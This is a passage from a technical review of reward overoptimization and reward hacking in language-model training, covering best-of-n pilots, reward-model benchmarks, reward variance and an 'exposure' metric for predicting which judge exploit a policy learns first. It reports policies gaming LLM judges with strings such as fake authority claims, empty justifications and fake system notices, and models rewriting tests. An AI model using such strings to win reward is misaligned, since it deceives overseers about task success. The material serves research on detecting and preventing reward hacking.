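In both papers, the best-of-n pilot erred toward false reassurance, as the $np$ bound would lead one to expect. Neither paper establishes whether best-of-n would still mislead if it could optimize as far as the training run, because that would take an impractical amount of compute.

### When a small n gives a misleading gain

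Even within best-of-n, results at small $n$ can fail to predict results at large $n$. Suppose that gold reward equals a response's percentile in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 0.1% of responses are exploits worth nothing. Average gold reward then rises from 0.50 with a single sample to 0.93 at best-of-16, peaks around $n = 31$, and is still 0.92 at best-of-64. A pilot that stopped there would make the proxy look excellent, but average gold reward falls to 0.37 at $n = 1{,}000$ and to practically zero at $n = 10{,}000$.

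Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze this pattern in general. As $n$ grows, they distinguish four possibilities:

- Gold reward keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
- It falls from the start.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.

A gain at small $n$ doesn't by itself rule out a later collapse, and a loss at small $n$ doesn't prove that the reward model is useless.

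Their theorem is too strong as stated. It says that these are the only possibilities, because gold reward can turn at most once for any bounded true reward. But if the top 0.001% of responses in the example above have a gold reward of 1, gold reward rises to 0.94, drops to about 0.06 at $n = 5{,}000$, and climbs back to nearly 1 at a million, so it turns twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if gold reward turns at most once as the proxy ranking increases. Many reward models seem to meet this condition, and no pilot will draw a million samples per prompt. Still, a developer who has found one peak has no mathematical guarantee that gold reward won't turn again.

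HedgeTune, the practical part of their work, doesn't depend much on this. Given both proxy and gold scores for a large set of responses, the algorithm finds the $n$ at which the expected gain from more samples turns negative. It needs no access to the policy's probabilities. In the setup from Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, it located the peak in gold reward in the runs where hacking occurred. Some proxies disagreed with the gold reward throughout, so the best choice was to leave the starting policy unchanged.

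This is a good way to use gold labels in a pilot, since the same labels give every point on the curve. However, the curve gives no information about responses missing from the set.

### Newer replications

The curves have survived several changes of model and data, although few of the newer studies test whether best-of-n predicts a training run.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled the gap that Gao and colleagues had left around training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold reward that any $n$ up to 8,192 could deliver. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that law, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by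 only about 40%. (The exact shape is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost equally well.)

The theory also suggests that the useful KL distance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that optimizing further adds risk without gain. A developer who doubles the preference data should therefore expect only slightly more room before overoptimization. But the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve, so it leaves out systematic flaws such as a bias toward longer responses.

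Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of reinforcement learning, based on the last section's formula for the optimal policy. This is weak evidence that results carry over from one method to the other, because the idealized version only reweights the same 8,192 responses per prompt. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 would be missing from about 92% of those pools, but actual training could still find it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real policy training to future work.

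Wolf and colleagues trained policies with PPO and retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons in each of four rounds. Gao and colleagues had calculated that splitting a given distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward if $a$ and $b$ stayed the same. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, so $a$ and $b$ probably changed. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth for all of them. A pilot on the first reward model would have overstated overoptimization in later rounds.

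The formula also seems to fit some training without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. The fit uses win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward, and a measure of reward margin instead of KL distance. This supports the general shape of the curve, but it is weak evidence that the formula can forecast, since a formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves after the fact.

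### How far to trust the gold reward

All of these results depend on the gold reward, which comes from a model with its own flaws. Gao and colleagues give an example of this, probably unintentionally. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. At $n = 10$ the proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer, which got a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which got −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it picked an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

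A gold model that resembles the proxy can miss hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and a language model that had never seen those comparisons. They found more hacking with the second judge. In Bhatnagar's image experiments, an automatic judge similar to the training reward instead missed more of the untrained model's correct images, and in one check the advantage it measured for reinforcement learning was about twice as large as the one people saw. A developer using these curves should therefore pick a gold reward that differs from the proxy in its training data and method, and check some of its verdicts by hand.

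*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports one of the few experiments without a synthetic gold reward, and compares the responses of successive checkpoints directly. The proxy was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. The policy beat its starting version 50.8% of the time after 79 steps of PPO against the proxy, but won only 46.8% after 158 steps. This pattern matches the synthetic results, and a pilot that stopped at step 79 would have missed the decline. However, 50.8% is close to chance, so the early gain may not be real.

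### A curve without a culprit

A perfect forecast of gold reward would show a developer roughly how much quality the run will lose and at what distance, but not which exploit causes the loss, so the developer still wouldn't know what to fix. Two reward models can have identical gold reward curves even if one overrates long answers and the other overrates flattery.

The average can also hide an exploit completely. If 1% of responses are exploits that each score five units lower in gold reward, the average falls by only 0.05. Nobody would notice a drop that small in the invented reinforcement learning example, where the gain peaks at 1.8.

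Best-of-n responses may show different problems from those in the responses of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues printed best-of-n and PPO answers to a few prompts. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model named the right airport, then added a garbled remark about a direct flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport, but then wrote a long paragraph repeating that it is a major hub for a variety of airlines. Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model had probably learned to favor length regardless of content. The best-of-n answers were poor and sometimes contained invented facts, but they were shorter, so a developer reading them might have looked for a problem with accuracy instead. These few examples can't show how often the two methods differ in this way.

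Eisenstein and colleagues identified exploits by comparing trained policies with the starting policy and with the preference data. In chat, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses after training against an ensemble. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries and increased copying from the source text, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers. Every reward model in the ensembles favored these changes, so disagreement among the models did not reveal the exploits.

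A pilot could probably have found some of these habits. If the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time on every prompt, 93% of best-of-32 draws would include at least one list, and a reward model that scored lists higher would often have selected it. A developer who counted lists in the selected responses could have noticed this preference before training. But the gold reward curve alone would not have given the developer a reason to count lists.

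## Whether reward model test scores track results after training

Most developers start with an *accuracy* test, which is simpler than counting lists. They run the reward model on a fixed set of prompts for which the best answer is already known, and count how often that answer gets the highest score. The test takes minutes and needs no samples from the policy.

Researchers test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts training results by training policies against many reward models and comparing the models' test scores with how well the policies perform. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive relationship, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if higher-scoring reward models tend to produce worse policies.

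### An early test with ten reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

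Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Narrower tests predicted PPO results poorly. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but only about 0.15 with PPO results.

Later work confirmed that reward model accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts results after training. Even 0.61 now looks optimistic, because all ten reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy.

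### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

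Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of best-of-16 answers on seven other tasks. They drew the answers from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation could therefore be lower for a strong policy.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train that same model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine evaluation tasks.

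| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary ones, matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

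The benchmark identifies very poor reward models, but PPO results level off above a score of about 50. The nine matched reward models have benchmark scores spanning almost 19 points, yet their policies finish within 1.2 points of one another, and the benchmark ranking does not usefully predict the policy ranking.

Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmark score and PPO result, but most of it comes from the one model that scored 6.1. Without that model, the correlation drops to about 0.2, and among the 14 that scored at least 49.8 it is about −0.7. A developer could reasonably use the benchmark to reject a reward model, but not to choose between two decent ones.

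The PPO figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, across several training settings. If a policy improved and later collapsed, its score would show only the improvement.

### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also had the three best results under best-of-16. Yet the top one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points in training, compared with at least 5.4 for every matched reward model. Best-of-16 used the same policy that PPO then trained, so testing on the right policy wasn't enough to predict the small gain.

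The three reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and Tulu 3 share a pretrained model and differ only in later training, so the mismatch is smaller than it sounds. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Four other benchmarks also ranked these reward models highly, but this is weak corroboration because scores on all five benchmarks correlate at 0.89 or more with one another.

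Training prompts also matter. Two reward models started from the same base model as the policy but were trained on different prompts, and the policies trained with them gained 2.9 and 4.4 points.

Nobody has established why the training failed. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, but they didn't test whether this was the cause. The evidence covers only five mismatched reward models and one policy, and average scores don't show whether the policy hacked the reward model or failed to learn.

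Even so, the result suggests that any pilot with a stand-in policy could be misleading. Suppose a developer builds the reward model from the large model planned for the full run, then pilots it on a small model from another family. The pilot has a mismatch that the full run won't have, so poor results could be a false alarm. If the reward model matches the small policy instead, the pilot could go well and the full run could go badly. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but they compared two sizes of GPT-3, so their finding doesn't show what happens when the policy comes from a different family.

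Policy size can also change how reward models rank. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. Policies trained with the direct judges usually ended up better, but the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better with a reasoning judge. A developer who piloted only on that policy would have picked the worse judge for most of the larger ones.

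### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which matters in training. *Reward variance* measures this spread as the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the variance is low and an update has little to reinforce.

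*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that as the variance of the reward model's scores falls, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for any measure of improvement, including gold reward.

In an invented example, a policy chooses among three answers. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another spreads its scores out but ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so it gets one of the three comparisons wrong.

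| Answer | True quality | Starting share | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 20% | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Average quality starts at 0.50. Best-of-4 sampling raises it to 0.79 with the accurate reward model and 0.66 with the other, so the accurate model does better in a best-of-n pilot.

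Now train the policy. A plain policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 changes each answer's logit (the logarithm of its relative probability) by

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. For the excellent answer, the first update is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 with the accurate model and 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152 with the other. After ten updates, average quality is 0.51 with the accurate model and 0.88 with the less accurate one.

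Both policies would eventually settle on the excellent answer, so the accurate reward model only makes training slower in this example. GRPO would remove most of that difference in speed, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. The theorem covers plain policy-gradient training, with or without a KL penalty.

The paper's experiments show the same effect in a real language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Five ordinary reward models were right about 59% to 66% of the time on the policy's own outputs. A sixth, a compressed copy of the gold reward, had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Training with it raised gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The correlation was highest,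 at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which the researchers built so that accuracy would fail to predict the gain.

Training on a proxy beat training on the gold reward itself over the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gains from a proxy leveled off sooner, and gold reward could then fall because of hacking. A short pilot therefore favors reward models that produce fast gains, including some that would do worse in a long run.

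Variance also depends on the policy. A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model differed by policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised proxy reward the most, but gold reward didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low. Differences in variance might explain part of the mismatch in RewardBench 2, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure variance.

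Variance also doesn't explain every case in which a less accurate reward model produces a better language model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that small T5 language models learned best from moderately accurate reward models on three question-answering criteria. The reward model that led to the best results gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

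The paper on reward variance also found that reward models tended to cause hacking when their accuracy was high on other models' outputs but low on the policy's own. This suggests testing reward models on the policy's outputs. Wen and colleagues had tried that and found no consistent benefit, so it is a sensible precaution but not proven to help.

### A good average can hide a hack

Newer studies mostly find a weak link between accuracy and training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each. They designed a version of accuracy that ignores some harmless mistakes, such as misranking two answers that both score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted gold reward better than plain accuracy, but correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports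 that, among reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, susceptibility to hacking mattered more than the benchmark score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a hack that an accuracy test missed. It compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on all three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily with both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

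On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the judge RRM-32B rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but only because it has bullet points, which a policy can add without being sympathetic. Across seven judges, accuracy alone correlated with the policy's results at 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the seven had been trained to do well on that second measure, so it still needs an independent test.

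Accuracy correlated poorly with results after training almost entirely because of one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures give correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.8, which would have made accuracy look like a good pilot test. Accuracy tracked ordinary differences between judges fairly well but failed for RRM-32B, the case that involved a collapse.

Every study in this section measures average quality, which can hide a rare exploit just as a gold reward curve can. Suppose a reward model with a high benchmark score were changed so that one nonsense string always got the maximum score. The benchmark score would stay the same if the string wasn't among the benchmark's answers. Best-of-16 results would also barely change if the policy rarely wrote the string, but the full run could still make it common.

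Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training over a limited time, but the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Suppose the proxy overrates the string by 1 point, and the developer wants a guarantee that it will shift no more than 5% of the policy's probability. With the update rule from the three-answer example, and treating one update as one unit of time, the string must start out rarer than about one in 220,000 for a single update and about one in 5 billion for two. The exploit may stay harmless for much longer, but the theorem can't guarantee it for a run of any realistic length.

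## Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

An accuracy score doesn't indicate which exploit will cause trouble, and a list of known flaws isn't enough to predict it either. Huang and colleagues probed two related judges and found that both accepted many junk answers, yet the policy exploited only the one they had fine-tuned.

Averaged over all 13 kinds of junk answer, the original judge accepted 12.3% and the fine-tuned one 18.8%. That difference is in the expected direction, but the fine-tuned judge accepted gibberish, one of the policy's two main exploits, only about half as often as the original did (10.6% against 20.8%). The hacking also appeared on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on a second set of math problems and after about 200 on general science questions.

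Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. The policy may instead have rarely written the answers that would have fooled the judge. Static probes don't measure how often a policy writes such answers, and neither do automated tests of grading programs, such as those in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which check for bugs like accepting the first number in a response as the final answer. Lyu and colleagues measured both the judge and the policy before training, and tested whether the combination predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first.

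### Exposure

An exploit's *propensity* is how often the starting policy produces it, and its *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts it as correct. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two the exploit's *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. The exposure figures below are these per-step numbers.

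In one run, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and the policy produced 256 responses per step. The junk answers included one that claimed authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") and one that gave an empty justification ("Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems").

| | Claim of authority | Empty justification |
|---|---|---|
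| Propensity | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected responses per step | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure (rewarded responses per step) | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The policy writes the claim of authority almost four times as often as the empty justification, so the claim earns more than twice as many rewards. In training, the policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. A developer who probed only the judge would have worried more about the empty justification, which the judge rewards at a higher rate.

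If an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the exploit rewarded most often at the start of training should take hold first.

### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues used a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and math problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 exploit patterns. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, and one came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an opener such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. They fixed one string for each pattern, except gibberish, which was random each time, and submitted it to each judge as the answer to each of 471 problems. A string's false-positive rate can differ from its pattern's average by up to 67 percentage points, so the choice of string matters a lot.

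The policy almost never wrote any of these strings on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns, or one every 36 training steps. The researchers therefore *seeded* the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced by junk strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They built three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages, so each pattern appeared at a different percentage in each policy. The percentages didn't depend on the false-positive rates, so a string that a judge often accepted could be rare in one policy and common in another.

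They then measured each pattern's propensity from 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one training run produces. By the rule of three, a pattern that appears in none of them has an exposure of at most 0.19.

The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only reward:

- 24 core runs combined four judges, the three starting policies, and either hard problems (which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts) or easy ones (five to seven times).
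- Nine runs used hard problems and three other judges, to test whether the results carried over.
- Three control runs used hard problems and a policy without any seeded patterns.

### Which pattern the policy exploited first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it started with the one that had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor.

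Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates exploited from unexploited patterns in the core runs. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Score | AUROC in the core runs | Right about the first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
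| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |

The false-positive rate comes close to exposure on AUROC because many patterns are easy to rule out. One of the four core judges, for example, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems. Exposure did much better at the harder task of choosing among the few patterns that the policy could plausibly come to exploit.

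The result of 12 out of 12 is less decisive than it sounds because the runs share only three seeded starting policies, so they aren't independent tests. All the exploitation in the core runs also involved just four of the 14 patterns. On the three additional judges, exposure predicted correctly in all five runs with exploitation, and the false-positive rate did so in three.

Exposure also predicted fairly well whether hacking would occur at all. In the core runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became widespread. The same cutoff correctly classified eight of the nine runs with the additional judges.

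This partly explains why, on hard problems, all three starting policies exploited the fine-tuned judge but only one exploited the original. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The one policy that exploited the original judge was also the only one with a pattern whose exposure under that judge exceeded 1.92.

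That single case also counts against the guess about weak policies. Huang and colleagues used a policy with 7 billion parameters, and a policy with 1.5 billion managed to exploit the original judge once it wrote the right string often enough. (The gibberish remains unexplained.)

Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited earlier. In a fit to the 12 runs, the number of steps before exploitation took off was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would therefore take off around step 560, well after these runs ended. The cutoff of 1.92 may partly reflect the 300-step limit, so exposures below it may not be safe in a longer run. But seeded strings tend to fade unless the judge accepts them often, so some low-exposure patterns might never take off.

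The experiments didn't vary the batch size either. With 256 responses per step, 1.92 rewarded exploits is 0.75% of the batch. It's unclear whether the count or the percentage matters for a larger batch.

### Blocking a known exploit

A developer who finds a likely exploit will usually try to patch it. Lyu and colleagues imitated this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. They picked runs where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different patterns once the rule was in place, and they recorded their predictions before training.

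Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In two of those three runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had without the rule. These two successes are therefore weaker evidence than a new prediction would be. In the third, the rule blocked the exploit that the policy had originally used against the fine-tuned judge, and the policy switched to the pattern with the next-highest exposure.

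The failed prediction was that the policy would imitate a system notice telling the judge to accept. Instead, the policy exploited the claim of authority, which ranked only third by exposure. The judge accepted the fake notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so writing the notice gained the policy almost nothing.

In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later. So patching the most exposed flaw delays exploitation very little if the next one is also above the cutoff. A developer who can fix only three of twenty flaws should probably fix the three with the highest exposure, then check whether the fourth's exposure is low enough to leave it unpatched.

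### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, junk strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far too many for a developer to overlook. Lyu and colleagues therefore built six more starting policies, each with only two seeded patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In every pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, so one of the two scores had to be wrong about which pattern the policy would exploit first. They again recorded their predictions before training.

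| Exploited first (exposure) | Other seeded pattern (exposure) | Score that picks the wrong one | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (3.33) | Empty justification (1.35) | False-positive rate | Step 82 | Step 60 |
| Claim of authority (3.37) | Empty justification (0.89) | False-positive rate | Step 81 | Step 50 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | False-positive rate | Step 62 | Step 40 |
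| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | False-positive rate | Step 59 | Step 40 |
| Empty justification (3.23) | Fake system notice (1.43) | Propensity | Step 84 | Step 60 |
| Empty justification (3.66) | Fake system notice (1.55) | Propensity | Step 74 | Step 50 |

The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs. This is the best evidence that both factors matter, because neither factor alone correctly predicts which pattern was exploited first in all six.

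The timing forecasts were weaker. Every onset fell inside its 90% window, but the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 in the first row), and all six onsets came earlier than predicted. The consistently early onsets suggest that the formula from the main runs doesn't fully apply here, perhaps because fewer junk strings were competing.

These predictions were also fairly easy, because the higher exposure in each run was more than twice the lower one. The researchers trained a starting policy only if its measured propensities cleanly separated the predictions, and they dropped an earlier pair of patterns that failed this check. The prediction that failed in the blocking runs was harder, because the patterns ranked second and third had exposures of 2.15 and 2.04. Exposure probably works better for identifying a clear favorite than for ranking patterns with similar exposures.

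### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

None of the 12 core runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some patterns on those problems had exposures as high as 9.4. Seven of the 12 matching runs on hard problems did. The judges accepted 14.7% of the junk answers on both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

The difference comes from how GRPO compares responses within a group. With eight responses per prompt and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage formula simplifies. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

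$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted around 21% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The formula gives accepted responses advantages of about 1.8 and 0.7, respectively, so training reinforces an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

That factor alone doesn't explain why exposures of 9.4 led nowhere. The judge also rejects some exploits, and each rejection pushes the policy away from the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$, the average advantage of writing it is proportional to

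$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the group's responses in general. For the claim of authority, with $f$ at 61%, this comes to about 0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. The same string with the same judge goes from a strong push to a slight penalty. This also explains the fake system notice, which the judge accepted barely more often than an ordinary answer.

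Lyu and colleagues also weighted this average advantage by propensity instead of using plain exposure. The resulting score also picked the right pattern in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs, but still got only three of the four blocking runs right. It raised the AUROC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by ranking the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. The score needs just one more measurement, the share of ordinary responses that the judge accepts, so a developer might as well compute it.

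Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a compatible result from theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They model training as smooth gradient ascent against a fixed judge and find that two terms determine when exploits become a larger share of accepted responses. The first grows with the share that exploits already have, so hacking can reinforce itself. The second can raise or lower that share, depending on whether changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. At an exposure of 3.3, exploits are about 6% of accepted responses on the hard problems but only 2% on the easy ones, so the self-reinforcing term would start out about three times as large for the hard ones.

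Switching to another version of GRPO probably wouldn't remove the effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a bias related to question difficulty to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts. On very easy prompts, though, the large advantages are negative and apply to the few rejected answers. Without the division, an accepted exploit's advantage is $1-q$, or about 0.79 on the hard problems and 0.36 on the easy ones, so it is still more than twice as large on the hard problems.

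Easy prompts aren't necessarily safe. If the judge accepts a pattern 90% of the time, the pattern's average advantage on easy problems is still positive, at about a third of its value on hard ones, so the pattern might spread in a run longer than 300 steps. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixes of sources. The gap in acceptance rates persisted within a single source, but nobody trained on single-source sets.

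Models also seem more likely to hack harder tasks in other settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models exploitable puzzles at five difficulty levels, and the models mostly hacked more as the puzzles got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used the exploits on standard tasks but used them on 1.8% and 1.2% of harder ones. A pilot on easy prompts could therefore underestimate both how often the policy tries an exploit and how strongly training reinforces it. Prompt order may matter too. When Deng and colleagues put easy coding problems first, hacking took over earlier than with many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems at the end produced few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

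### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure is measured on the starting policy, which the first exploit then changes. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took off after the first. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, below the cutoff, so a developer who relied on the audit would have dismissed it.

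The average-advantage formula shows how this happens. Once most responses in each group contain the claim of authority, $q$ rises toward that pattern's acceptance rate of 61%, so writing it brings almost no advantage over the rest of the group. But a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still has an average advantage of about 0.6. In all six runs, the second pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

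So the false-positive rate, which predicted the first exploit poorly, does help predict the second. It isn't sufficient, because the policy must still be producing the pattern when the opportunity arises. The top two rows of the two-pattern table show how unpredictable that is, since both runs used the same judge and the same pair of patterns. The empty justification disappeared from the run where it started at 0.59% of responses and took over the run where it started at 0.39%.

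The second exploit can matter more to a developer than the first, since it may be the one in the final model. A sensible audit would list the pattern with the highest exposure as the likely first problem, and also flag any pattern with a very high false-positive rate, even if the policy rarely produces it.

### Does seeding make the test too easy?

One objection is that Lyu and colleagues taught the policy the exploits and then predicted that it would use them. Their own results partly support this objection. When they replaced measured propensity with the seeded dose, the AUROC barely changed (0.971), and the score still picked the right pattern in all 12 runs, so measuring propensity mostly recovered the dose they had seeded. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation. In a further unseeded run against the fine-tuned judge from the puzzle, the policy produced only five junk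 answers in 76,800 responses.

The dose didn't decide the outcome by itself. Seven of the nine cases of exploitation in the core runs involved a pattern at the highest dose, and none involved one at the lowest. But four or five patterns shared the highest dose in each starting policy, and the pattern the policy wrote most often was the first exploit in only two of the 12 runs. The judge's false-positive rates had to account for the rest.

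They also argue that the two-pattern runs are close to realistic conditions, citing *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write code to solve arithmetic puzzles and kept the solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had cheated, for example by rewriting the test. After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so in reinforcement learning, and two peaked at 80% to 90% hacking. So a small share of exploits can get into training data by accident, although the 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs is roughly three times as much.

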